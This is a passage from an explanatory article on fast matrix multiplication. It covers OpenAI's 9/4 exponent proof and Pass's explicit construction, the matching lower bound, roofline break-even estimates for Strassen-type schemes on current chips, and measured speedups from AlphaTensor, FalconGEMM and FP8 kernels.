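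A polynomial can be represented as a list of coefficients. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes ab multiplications by the school method, but only a + b − 1 by interpolation, which evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the values in pairs, and reconstructs the product from the results. For two polynomials with three coefficients each, interpolation takes five multiplications instead of nine. If one polynomial has only one coefficient, the product is a number times a vector, which is the simplest kind of matrix product. Larger matrix products can be built from such pieces, so an efficient way of turning one large polynomial product into many small ones leads to efficient matrix multiplication.

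OpenAI's proof shows that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't give one. The company formalized the proof for complex numbers in about 20,700 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Human mathematicians soon reworked the argument. Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field (any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) did the same with a different main tool. By the end of October, Pass had given an explicit algorithm, and so had Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

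### Pass's construction

Pass's basic device, a polynomial packing, gets c + 2 results from only c polynomial multiplications. All the products share a left factor A, and their right factors are P₁ to P₍c+1₎ and Q. The polynomials' variable is z, and ε stands for a vanishingly small number.

1. For each j from 1 to c, form E_j = P_j − z·P_(j+1), and add one coefficient of ε·Q at the end of the list.
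2. Compute the c products A·E_j.
3. Shift each product one place further than the last and add them all up. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves A·P₁ at the low end, −A·P₍c+1₎ at the high end, and ε·A·Q starting between them.
4. If c is large enough, there is a gap between the two ends. Dividing the coefficients in the gap by ε gives the middle part of A·Q. Dropping the remaining terms with ε gives A·P₁. Subtracting A·E₁ from A·P₁ then gives A·P₂, and so on down the list.

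In the smallest case, c is 2 and all the factors are single numbers: α on the left, and p₁, p₂, p₃ and q on the right. Then E₁ = p₁ + (εq − p₂)z and E₂ = p₂ − p₃z. The shifted sum is

αE₁ + zαE₂ = αp₁ + εαq·z − αp₃·z²

The three coefficients give αp₁, αq and αp₃, and αp₂ is the first coefficient of αE₂. Two polynomial multiplications therefore produce four products. But each polynomial multiplication involves a list of length two, so together they take four ordinary multiplications and save nothing.

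Longer lists do better. If A and the P's have length L and c = 3L, the packing yields 1 + 2/c times as many results as multiplications, while the encoded lists are 1 + 3/c times as long as the originals. Pass increases the gain by using polynomials in 2d variables and packing in each variable separately, so that c^(2d) multiplications yield (c + 2)^(2d) results. Further steps give every product its own left factor and extend the saving to all three dimensions of the matrices.

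The construction proceeds in rounds. Each round multiplies the side of the matrices by about (1 + 2/c)^(4d) and the number of multiplications by about (1 + 3/(c − 1))^(6d). The exponent is the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, so d cancels:

threshold = (3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

Enough rounds produce a fixed scheme for a v×v grid, with an exponent that can be as close to the threshold as one likes. A program applies the scheme recursively to blocks, as it would Strassen's.

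| c | Results from c multiplications | Exponent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 102 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2.251 |

At c = 3, the threshold is already below Strassen's exponent, and at c = 10 it is 2.367, slightly below the laser method's best result. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the threshold approaches (3/2) · (3/2) = 9/4.

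### Why the algorithm is galactic

A galactic algorithm outperforms other algorithms only on inputs far larger than any that occur in practice. Pass calls his own algorithm galactic and its constants "enormous". It is galactic because of two sources of extra computation that the approximate growth rates above leave out and that become negligible only when d is large.

First, giving the products separate left factors nearly doubles the number of multiplications. This happens six times in each round, so the number grows by an extra factor of 64. Second, only some of the packed results have the right form for the next step. Pass guarantees a share of 1/(d + 1), which reduces the growth of the matrix side by a factor of (d + 1)².

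Take c = 4 and ask only that the scheme use fewer multiplications than the standard method, which has exponent 3. Pass's condition then simplifies to

2(d + 1) < 1.125^d

At d = 36 the left side is 74 and the right side is 69, so the condition fails. It first holds at d = 37, where the two sides are 76 and 78. The packing handles 6^74/38 products at once, or about 10⁵⁶, and the side of the grid is at least the square of that number, about 10¹¹². For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Matching Strassen's exponent with the same c requires d = 72 and a grid side of more than 10²²⁰.

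These figures come from a proof designed to be short, and a more careful construction could reduce them. But it would have to reduce the side of the grid by more than a hundred orders of magnitude to be useful for AI training.

### The matching lower bound

In October, Amanov and colleagues showed that no combination of the ingredients of OpenAI's proof could give an exponent below 9/4, which left open whether another approach could. On 24 November, OpenAI published a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field, so no approach can give a lower exponent.

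The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had never expected a proof of ω > 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in his field (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², had only improved the constant in front of n².

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the argument, a proof by contradiction. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to compress a certain kind of network, built from small components, that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Compressing the network repeatedly would eventually make it smaller than a separate theorem allows. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), two outside mathematicians noticed that this theorem answers a question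 about circuits that had been open since the 1970s.

The Lean proof establishes that the exponent is 9/4 over every field for programs that add, subtract and multiply, with each operation counted as one step. It also covers some rectangular matrix shapes. The written proof goes further by allowing division, which Strassen showed in 1973 does not change the exponent over infinite fields, and by giving a bound for every size. For n ≥ 2, multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions are used.

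### What the lower bound permits

The bound for particular sizes makes it possible to ask how much room the theorem leaves at the sizes that occur in training. At n = 8,192, the figures are:

| Method or bound | Multiplications | Reduction from n³ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 550 billion | – |
| Strassen's scheme, applied 13 times | 97 billion | 5.7-fold |
| OpenAI's lower bound, n^(9/4)/2 | 319 million | about 1,700-fold |
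| Bläser's lower bound, 2.5n² | 168 million | about 3,300-fold |

At n = 8,192, the theorem therefore allows an algorithm with about 1,700 times fewer multiplications than the standard method, or 300 times fewer than Strassen's. It is not evidence that such an algorithm exists, since the true minimum could be anywhere between the bound and the best known method. The new bound is less than twice Bläser's at this size, and it is weaker than Bläser's below n = 625.

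The theorem is even less informative about the small grids that practical schemes use. A 4×4 scheme with fewer than 4^(9/4) ≈ 22.6 multiplications would give an exponent below 9/4, so the theorem implies that at least 23 multiplications are needed. The record is 48, and the theorem does not show whether 47 is possible.

Training mostly multiplies rectangular matrices, and the corresponding results for these can be stronger. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n×√n matrix by a √n×n matrix has exponent 2, so the number of operations grows hardly faster than the size of the output. But in the feed-forward product of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model, the shared dimension is far larger than the square root of either outer dimension, so the product is much closer to the square case. The rectangular result also describes growth for very large n and has the same problem with constants.

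### Whether practical offshoots are likely

There is some reason to expect that the proof will eventually lead to something useful. OpenAI's argument contained no algorithm, but within four weeks two researchers had published explicit ones. Pass's packing is a new technique, and he shows that other kinds of product could replace the ones he uses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also writes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most recent AI-discovered algorithms appear galactic, and so impractical, but not all do.

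Between 1969 and the summer of 2026, theorists lowered the upper bound on the exponent from 2.807 to about 2.371, but none of the algorithms that improved on Strassen's 2.807 was used in a production kernel. A 2022 Quanta Magazine article described them as purely theoretical because they beat methods like Strassen's only on absurdly large matrices. Their constant factors were too large, and Pass's algorithm has the same weakness.

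Even with good constant factors, the latest improvement would be modest at the matrix sizes that matter for training. If an algorithm with exponent 2.25 had the same constant factor as one with exponent 2.371, it would need about a third as many operations at n = 8,192. A constant factor three times as large would cancel that gain, even without any extra memory traffic.

A practical result would more plausibly be a better scheme for a small grid. For example, a 4×4 scheme with 40 multiplications would use a sixth fewer than AlphaEvolve's and would be consistent with the theorem. Neither the proofs of the 9/4 result nor the searches by AI systems and random walks have produced one.

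## When fewer multiplications take less time on a chip

One level of Strassen's scheme needs less arithmetic than the standard method for matrices as small as 16 × 16. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (Pogue and Nicolici, 2025) compares this threshold with those of earlier CPU and GPU implementations, which began to save time only at sizes between 896 and 20,000. Much of the gap comes from moving data, because a fast scheme's additions involve little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. Most matrices in AI training fall within that range, so whether a fast scheme saves time depends on the chip.

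### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates the highest speed a program can reach from two properties of the chip, its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?*, state it as

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The limit, plotted against arithmetic intensity, rises in a straight line and then stays flat at the peak rate, like a roof. A program takes at least as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement. The two take equal time when the intensity equals ρ, the ratio of peak rate to bandwidth, with bandwidth measured in matrix elements per second.

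Zhu and colleagues list Nvidia's H20 at 148 trillion operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes per second. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the memory delivers 2 trillion elements per second, and ρ, the ratio of operations to elements delivered, is 74. The standard product of two n×n matrices performs 2n³ operations on 3n² elements, an intensity of 2n/3 operations per element. At n = 8,192 the intensity is about 5,500, far above ρ, so the product is compute-bound. Adding two matrices has an intensity of 1/3, so it is memory-bound.

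The model assumes that the chip computes and moves data at the same time. If a program cannot do both at once, its running time is the computing time plus the time spent moving data. Zhang and colleagues treat these as the two extremes, with real programs in between, and the difference matters a great deal for fast schemes.

### The four stages of a fast scheme

Zhu and colleagues divide a fast scheme into four stages. For one level of Strassen's scheme on n×n matrices, they look like this:

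| Stage | Work | Operations | Elements moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine A | Form seven sums from the four blocks of A | 1.25n² | 2.75n² |
| Combine B | Form seven sums from the four blocks of B | 1.25n² | 2.75n² |
| Multiply | Compute seven block products | 1.75n³ | 5.25n² |
| Combine results | Assemble the four blocks of C | 2n² | 2.75n² |

On an Nvidia chip, the multiply stage runs on the Tensor Cores. The other three stages only add and subtract, and they run on the general-purpose CUDA cores. Each processor in Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip has 128 CUDA cores and four Tensor Cores.

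The combining stages perform less than one operation for each element they move. Nvidia says the general-purpose cores of its H100 can do 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That is 40 operations for every 16-bit element the memory can deliver in the same time, so the cores spend nearly all of these stages waiting for data. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, even instantaneous additions would speed up the combining by less than 2%. The multiply stage stays compute-bound at these sizes, although working on smaller blocks halves its intensity to n/3.

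Memory traffic also depends on how the programmer writes the kernel. The four blocks of A appear 12 times in Strassen's seven sums, and a simple program reads a block from memory each time it appears. Zhu and colleagues' kernel instead loads the entries at the same position in all four blocks, computes all seven sums from them and writes out the results, so it reads A only once, as assumed in the table.

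They also fuse the last two stages. The chip computes the same small tile of all seven products and adds each one into C, so the products never reach main memory and the final stage moves n² elements instead of 2.75n². The sums of A and B still go through main memory, because Zhu and colleagues found that fusing everything would need far too much on-chip memory unless the kernel repeated work and memory reads.

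Earlier kernels instead ran each of the seven products as a separate task that combined its own inputs. This avoids storing the sums, but the tasks load the same blocks repeatedly, and several of them need to update the same block of C at once.

### The break-even size

A fast scheme saves time on the matrix units and spends time on memory traffic. Suppose that it saves a share s of the multiplications, and that its sums take up a times as much space as A and b times as much as B. For Strassen's scheme, s is 1/8, and a and b are both 7/4, since seven sums replace four blocks. With the last two stages fused, the scheme is faster than the standard method if

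2MNK × s ÷ (peak FLOP/s) > (MK(1 + a) + KN(1 + b) + MN) ÷ (elements per second)

The left side is the arithmetic time saved, and the right side is the time spent on combining. Rearranged, this is Zhu and colleagues' condition:

2MNK × s ÷ (MK(1 + a) + KN(1 + b) + MN) > ρ

For Strassen's scheme on square matrices, the top is n³/4 and the bottom is 2.75n² + 2.75n² + n² = 6.5n². The condition becomes **n/26 > ρ**. Without fusion, the bottom is 8.25n² and the condition is n/33 > ρ. The time saved, as a share of the standard method's time, is

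0.125 − 3.25ρ/n

On the H20, the break-even size is 26 × 74, or about n = 1,900. The next table repeats the calculation for other chips. The break-even sizes and savings are calculated from published specifications, not measured.

| Chip | 16-bit matrix rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | ρ | Break-even n | Time saved at n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 74 | 1,900 | 9.6% |
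| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 2.8 | 328 | 8,500 | −0.5% |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 417 | 10,800 | −4.0% |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 591 | 15,400 | −10.9% |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2,500 | 8.0 | 625 | 16,300 | −12.3% |

A negative figure means that Strassen's scheme takes longer. The H100 and Blackwell Ultra rates are half of Nvidia's headline numbers, which apply only when half of the entries in one matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. Nvidia's page for its rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips doesn't mention this condition for 16-bit arithmetic, but the server vendor SuperX does on its page *NVIDIA GB300*.

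The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export controls, is the outlier. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate but more bandwidth, which makes it close to ideal for fast schemes. A speedup measured on an H20 is therefore weak evidence of one on an H100, where the same formula predicts a slowdown at n = 8,192.

### New chips and smaller number formats

Ballard, Demmel and colleagues noted in *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2011) that arithmetic speed had for years been growing faster than memory speed. When that happens, break-even rises, as it did slightly from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra. But Rubin, according to Nvidia's product page, has 1.6 times Blackwell Ultra's 16-bit rate and 2.4 times its bandwidth, which lowers break-even by a third. A preliminary data sheet that Nvidia issued in June 2026 listed Rubin's bandwidth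 as 22 TB/s instead of 19.2, which alone would put break-even at 9,500.

Rubin looks worse in 8-bit arithmetic, which many developers now use for training. Its 8-bit matrix rate is 17,500 trillion operations per second, more than four times its 16-bit rate, but memory delivers only twice as many elements per second because each is half the size. If the sums also fit into eight bits, ρ rises to 911 and break-even to about 23,700. On the H100, ρ is the same in both formats.

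In the 64-bit arithmetic used for scientific computing, the H100's ρ is only 160 and break-even is near 4,200. Strassen's scheme could therefore be useful to a physicist on the same chip where it slows down AI training.

### The matrices of a real model

The matrices used in training are rarely square. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens in the forward pass of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model, the feed-forward product has dimensions M = 8,192, K = 5,120 and N = 26,624. With these dimensions, the condition becomes 394 > ρ. Using fewer multiplications would save about 10% of the time on a single H20 but add 6% on a single H100.

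The two backward products, which make up two thirds of the arithmetic, are less favorable to the scheme. They have the same three dimensions, but the largest matrix, M × N, is now an input, and the scheme has to write out sums of its inputs, whereas it writes the output only once. The left side of the condition drops to 328 for the product that adjusts the weights and 275 for the one that passes derivatives to the layer below.

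A developer can raise these figures by processing more tokens at once. On an H100, the forward product breaks even at about 22,000 tokens. The backward products never break even, because their figures stay below 391 and 435 at any batch size, while the H100's ρ is 591.

Splitting the weight matrix across chips makes this worse by lowering the figure. The forward product with 8,192 tokens has a figure of only 184 on each GPU when it is split over eight.

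A company that serves a finished model can combine the weights once and store the sums, because the weights no longer change. For square matrices, this improves the condition from n/26 to n/15, but the weights take up 75% more memory. In training, the weights change with every update, so the chip must recompute the sums each time.

### What the formula leaves out

**Overlap between stages** matters most. The formula assumes that the chip never combines and multiplies at the same time. On an H100 at n = 8,192, the multiply stage takes 87.5% as long as the whole standard product and the combining takes 23.4%, for a total of 110.9%. If the chip could do all the combining while it multiplies, the total would be 87.5%, and the scheme would take 12.5% less time than the standard method instead of 11% more.

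It is hard to say how close a kernel can get to that. The first product cannot start before its inputs are ready. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the chip lacks the power to run Tensor Cores and CUDA cores at the same time. Zhu and colleagues found that their combining stages do not fully overlap with the multiplication on the H20. Still, a well-designed kernel could do better than the H100 figures in the table.

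The formula is also slightly biased against fast schemes because it counts the time they take to write C but treats the standard method as writing C during its arithmetic, with no added time. If the fast schemes' write time were also left out, the condition would be n/22 > ρ.

Caches, the small fast memories on the chip, can speed up or slow down the multiplication. In the formula, every sum goes to main memory and back. But an n = 2,048 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes up 8 megabytes, and the H100-based chip that Zhang and colleagues tested has a 50-megabyte cache, so a kernel that uses its sums soon after forming them may be able to read them from the cache. With larger matrices, processors can compete for cache space. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, processors working on different products kept pushing each other's data out of the H20's cache.

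The resulting traffic used so much power that the chip cut its clock from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz. If the clock stayed that low for the whole product, a 12.5% saving would shrink to about 2%, even if the combining took no time. Zhu and colleagues fixed the problem by reordering the work so that most processors handle the same product at the same time.

Power limits also slow the standard method, and this favors fast schemes. If an H100 can sustain only 70% of its peak rate, its effective ρ is 414 and the break-even size falls to about 10,800. Break-even sizes calculated from data-sheet peaks are therefore too high.

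### More levels of recursion

A second level of Strassen's scheme raises the saving in multiplications from 12.5% to 23.4%, but requires storing more intermediate data. In *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, Dayton and Baker (2026) calculate that storing all the block products takes (7/4)^L × n² elements for L levels. That is 1.75n² for one level, 3.1n² for two and 5.4n² for three.

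The time taken depends on whether the kernel handles the two levels one after another or together. If it handles them one after another, it writes out seven sums of A's blocks, then reads each one back to form seven smaller sums. If it handles them together, as a single scheme for a 4×4 grid, it reads the 16 blocks of A once and writes out all 49 sums directly. The traffic figures in the next table come from counting the blocks that each version reads and writes while combining them.

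| Version of Strassen's scheme | Combining traffic | Condition | Break-even on H20 | Break-even on H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level, rereading blocks for each sum | 13.5n² | n/54 > ρ | 4,000 | 31,900 |
| One level, reading blocks once | 8.25n² | n/33 > ρ | 2,400 | 19,500 |
| One level, last two stages fused | 6.5n² | n/26 > ρ | 1,900 | 15,400 |
| Two levels, one after another | 19.6n² | n/42 > ρ | 3,100 | 24,700 |
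| Two levels at once | 9.1n² | n/19.5 > ρ | 1,400 | 11,500 |

Two levels of Strassen's scheme have a much higher break-even size than one level if they are handled one after another. Handling them at once brings the break-even size below that of one level, because the saving nearly doubles while the traffic grows by only 40%. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme has a slightly lower break-even size still, saving time when n/18 > ρ. At n = 8,192 on an H20, the formula predicts a saving of 20.9% for AlphaEvolve's scheme, compared with 19.3% for two levels of Strassen's scheme at once.

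These figures are optimistic for large grids because the formula ignores the space a kernel needs on the chip. Each processor has to hold pieces of 16 input blocks and 49 sums, and later add each product into several of the 16 output blocks. On an A100, according to Zhu and colleagues, AlphaTensor's larger schemes needed so much on-chip memory that the software fell back to plain Strassen.

To limit the memory that recursion needs, Dayton and Baker apply Strassen's scheme again to only four of the seven products at each level and compute the other three by the standard method. The storage for products then stays at 1.75n² however deep the recursion goes, but the scheme can never save more than 25% of the multiplications. With three levels of recursion, it took 80% as long as a standard library in their CPU tests.

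*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) applies another method to 48-multiplication schemes. The method converts the matrices to a different form before the recursion starts, so that each level needs fewer additions. The new form has d blocks where the original has 16, with d anywhere from 16 to 47. If t additions and scalings remain at each level, the leading term of the total operation count is (1 + t/(48 − d)) × n^2.79. A larger d can make t smaller, but it also means more data. That trade suits hardware on which additions are the bottleneck, but it could easily make multiplication slower on a GPU limited by memory access.

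### Lower bounds on data movement

The extra traffic is not an unavoidable price of using fewer multiplications. Ballard and colleagues proved how much data a recursive scheme like Strassen's must move between a fast memory that holds S numbers and a slow memory that holds the matrices. Up to a constant factor, it is

(n/√S)^τ × S

where τ is the scheme's exponent, 2.807 for Strassen's. The standard method follows the same formula with τ = 3. For large matrices, then, Strassen's scheme can move *less* data than the standard method, by a factor that grows as (n/√S)^0.19.

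A simple recursion achieves this by splitting the matrices until the blocks fit into fast memory, then multiplying them there without further memory traffic. Each level of combining blocks moves 7/4 times as much data as the level above it, but there are fewer block products to load at the end than in standard multiplication.

The advantage is small at the sizes that matter for training. A 50-megabyte cache holds 25 million 16-bit numbers, so √S is 5,000. The factor is 1.1 at n = 8,192 and 1.7 at ten times that size, and the unknown constants could easily outweigh either. The standard method can also overlap most of its data transfers with arithmetic, whereas the combining stages have little arithmetic to overlap with theirs. The theorem is therefore consistent with the break-even formula but cannot replace it.

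Ballard and colleagues assume that the program never computes an intermediate value twice. Their bound holds for any order of the operations, but the proof relies on the structure of the scheme's computation graph, which records the values that go into each operation. *Communication lower bounds for nested bilinear algorithms* (2021) derives bounds from the scheme's coefficients instead, so they also cover other computation graphs for the same scheme.

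Similar bounds apply to traffic between chips. If p processors split a matrix multiplication and have just enough memory for the matrices, each has to exchange about n²/p^0.5 numbers with the standard method and n²/p^0.6 with Strassen's, again up to constants. *Communication-Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Strassen's Matrix Multiplication* (2012) describes an algorithm designed to reach the lower figure. The ratio between the two figures is about 1.2 for eight GPUs, the number over which the K2 Team split its matrices, and reaches 2 only at around a thousand GPUs.

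There is no such gain for attention. FlashAttention is a kernel that computes attention without writing the large table of token-to-token scores to main memory. *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (2024) proves that, with a cache of practical size, no algorithm can move substantially less data than FlashAttention, even if it uses fast matrix multiplication.

### Combining blocks inside the matrix unit

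Running the combining stages on the much faster matrix units (Tensor Cores) would still mean waiting for the same data. These units could do the work in principle, because forming seven sums from four blocks amounts to multiplying by a 7×4 table of coefficients. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a simpler memory-bound task, multiplying every entry of a list by a constant. The Tensor Core version was slightly slower than the ordinary one on both GPUs they tried.

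New hardware could avoid the trip to memory. Pogue and Nicolici designed a matrix unit that performs Strassen's additions itself. It contains seven small grids of multiply-and-add cells, one for each of Strassen's products. Rows of adders in front of the grids form the sums of A's and B's blocks and pass them straight to the multipliers. More adders behind the grids assemble C, so no intermediate results return to memory. The matching rows of all four blocks sit at a single memory address, so one read supplies everything the adders need in a clock cycle. To add a second level of Strassen's method, the designer replaces each of the seven grids with a smaller copy of the whole unit.

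They built the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. It matched the throughput of a conventional design while using 12.5% fewer multipliers with one level, or about 23% fewer with two, and roughly the same amount of other circuitry. It does this for matrices as small as 24 × 24, which nearly eliminates the break-even size. An earlier FPGA design by León-Vega and colleagues, which handled only 2×2 matrices, used up to 12.5% fewer multipliers but needed 25–40% more general-purpose logic for the adders.

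The saving is in chip area, which a designer could use for more multipliers. An AI chip would probably not gain much, because multipliers take up only part of it and adding two numbers can produce a result that is one bit longer. On an FPGA, where multipliers come in fixed sizes, the extra bit takes no more area as long as it fits. On a custom chip, a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8-bit to 9-bit whole numbers makes each multiplier about 27% larger. Seven of these take up 11% more area than eight of the originals. With 16-bit numbers, the seven larger multipliers would save about 1%.

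With floating-point formats, which AI training uses, the chip can instead round the sums back to their original length, but this reduces accuracy. As developers move to 8-bit and 4-bit training, there is less precision to spare.

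## Measured speed and accuracy of fast schemes

In measurements, Strassen's scheme saves time on an Nvidia H20 and loses time on an H100, as the break-even formula predicts. Fast schemes have also run faster than standard libraries on older chips and on CPUs, typically by 10% or a little more. However, their results are less accurate than the standard method's, and the loss of accuracy becomes serious in the 8-bit formats that many developers now use for training.

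### AlphaTensor's schemes for two chips

In a 2022 experiment, Fawzi and colleagues made running time part of AlphaTensor's reward and searched for fast ways to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. Each scheme split each matrix into a 4×4 grid of 2,048 × 2,048 blocks and used an ordinary kernel to multiply the blocks. Whenever AlphaTensor found a correct scheme, a server with the target chip compiled and timed it. The reward included the ratio between this time and that of two levels of Strassen's scheme. One search targeted Nvidia's V100 with 32-bit numbers, and the other targeted Google's TPU v2 with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training.

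Fawzi and colleagues reported that their algorithms multiply large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used ones. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, gives median gains of 8.5% on the V100 and 10.3% on the TPU for matrices of size 8,192, the size used in the search. Replacing 64 block products with 49 would make the multiplication 31% faster if additions and memory traffic took no time, so about two thirds of the possible gain was lost.

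Two levels of Strassen's scheme were already about 4% faster than Nvidia's standard library on the V100, and 6.6% faster than the standard method on the TPU. AlphaTensor's own contribution at this size was therefore about 4% on each chip. It was larger for bigger matrices, as these TPU v2 speedups over the standard method show:

| Matrix size | Strassen, two levels | AlphaTensor, tuned for 8,192 | AlphaTensor, tuned for 16,384 |
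|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

The tuned schemes use more additions than Strassen's. They were faster because the compiler could merge those additions into fewer separate operations, so the gain depends on the compiler as well as the chip. When Fawzi and colleagues ran the V100's scheme on the TPU and the TPU's scheme on the V100, each was slower than the scheme tuned for that chip.

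Differences of a few percent are also hard to measure, because a GPU changes its clock speed as it runs. In early timings, one scheme's advantage over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6%. Fawzi and colleagues therefore alternated the two schemes and took medians, and they fixed the V100's clock speed for the final figures. Their timings exclude cutting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result. They expected a hand-written kernel to do this in almost no extra time.

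The computational scientist Jed Brown (2022) noted that the tests seemed to cover only square matrices. He also recalled earlier work in which Strassen's scheme alone had gained more than 10% on CPUs.

These results are weak evidence about performance on current training hardware. Both chips date from 2017. The V100's Tensor Cores accept only 16-bit inputs, so the 32-bit test ran on general-purpose cores with about an eighth of the Tensor Cores' peak rate. When multiplication is slower, a fast scheme's extra memory traffic adds proportionally less to the runtime.

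### FalconGEMM on five devices

FalconGEMM, by Zhu and colleagues at Tencent, Nvidia and several universities and institutes, is the broadest test so far. It covers 960 matrix products, which combine 24 weight-matrix shapes from the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B and the video generator HunyuanVideo with 40 batch sizes from 512 to 20,480 rows. For each product, FalconGEMM predicts which of AlphaTensor's published schemes would be fastest, and uses the standard method if it predicts no gain.

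| Device and number format | Standard library | Gain over all shapes | Gain where a fast scheme ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, 8-bit | CUTLASS | 7.59% | 11.20% |
| Nvidia H20, 16-bit | cuBLAS | 7.50% | 11.06% |
| Nvidia A100, 32-bit | cuBLAS | 11.82% | 17.03% |
| AMD CPU, 32-bit | OpenBLAS | 12.17% | 12.55% |
| Intel CPU, 32-bit | MKL | 12.94% | 14.33% |
| ARM CPU, 32-bit | ACL | 17.85% | 17.85% |

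If the standard fallback gives no speedup, the two columns imply that fast schemes ran on about two thirds of the shapes on the GPUs and nearly all of them on the CPUs. CPUs do arithmetic much more slowly relative to their memory speed, which suits fast schemes, but memory capacity can still be a problem. The partial Strassen scheme that took 80% as long as a standard library in Dayton and Baker's CPU tests needs 2.25 times as much memory.

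Number format matters as much as the chip. The A100 result is for 32-bit numbers, whereas large training runs mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the break-even formula gives a threshold of about n = 10,000 for Strassen's scheme. Zhu and colleagues give no 16-bit results for the A100.

FalconGEMM was 12–56% faster than AlphaTensor's own implementation, which exceeded the hardware's peak on a few very large shapes but was often slower than the standard method on small ones. Because FalconGEMM uses AlphaTensor's coefficients, the difference comes from the kernels and from choosing a suitable scheme for each shape. For comparison, going from 49 to 48 multiplications removes 2% of them.

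Some of the measured gain probably reflects weak baselines. In a separate test on the H20, Zhu and colleagues measured gains of 3% to 17% over cuBLAS with only one level of Strassen's scheme. One level replaces eight products with seven, which can make a multiplication at most 14% faster, so cuBLAS must have been running below its best where the gain reached 17%. The standard method also keeps improving. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) reports a kernel for Nvidia's B200 that is on average 4.9% faster than the best cuBLAS option, without reducing the number of multiplications.

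### From single products to whole models

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the matrix products in the linear layers of all three models and measured prefill, the stage in which a trained model processes its input before producing output. Prefill became 18.12% faster on the A100 in 32-bit arithmetic, 12.24% faster on the H20 in 16-bit and 11.46% faster on the H20 in 8-bit.

The 8-bit gain for whole models exceeds the 7.59% for single products, even though a whole model also does work that fast schemes don't speed up. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues combined the blocks of the finished model's fixed weights in advance and left that step out of the running time. They also merged the conversion to 8-bit numbers with the combining of the inputs, which made small batches up to 46% faster, a gain that doesn't come from saving multiplications.

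Training can't use that shortcut, and its backward pass suits fast schemes less well. For training on the same chips, the prefill figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

*Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Strassen's scheme in 8-bit floating point (FP8) on chips more typical of large training clusters. The scheme was at least as fast as the standard 8-bit method on the H20, but 11–21% slower on the H100 and 10–15% slower on the H200, which has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but faster memory. The break-even formula predicted that it would be 11% slower on the H100 at n = 8,192, so the formula, if anything, underestimated the slowdown.

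*Beyond Accuracy* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the same group's results with 8-bit integer kernels for the H20. With one level of Strassen's scheme, their first version took two to three times as long as the standard method, and with two levels it took 28 times as long. After optimization, one level took 89–92% of the standard time, close to the 87.5% expected from the multiplication count. Two levels took 81–86%, against a limit of 77%. The group then ran the one-level version in SGLang, a program for serving language models. It handled 1.2–5.6% more work than SGLang's own 8-bit path, on four models and on workloads ranging from long prompts to multi-turn agent sessions. A saving of about 10% on the matrix products thus became a gain of a few percent for the whole system, even though the H20 suits fast schemes.

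There is no known published case of a large training run that used a fast scheme. Zhu and colleagues describe FalconGEMM as a response to the schemes' "absence in production-level Deep Learning". The nearest example in their survey of earlier work is StraGCN, which uses Strassen's scheme to train graph neural networks, a much smaller kind of model.

### Why block sums lose accuracy

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so its rounding error is proportional to its size. Fast schemes produce large intermediate numbers that cancel, but their rounding errors remain.

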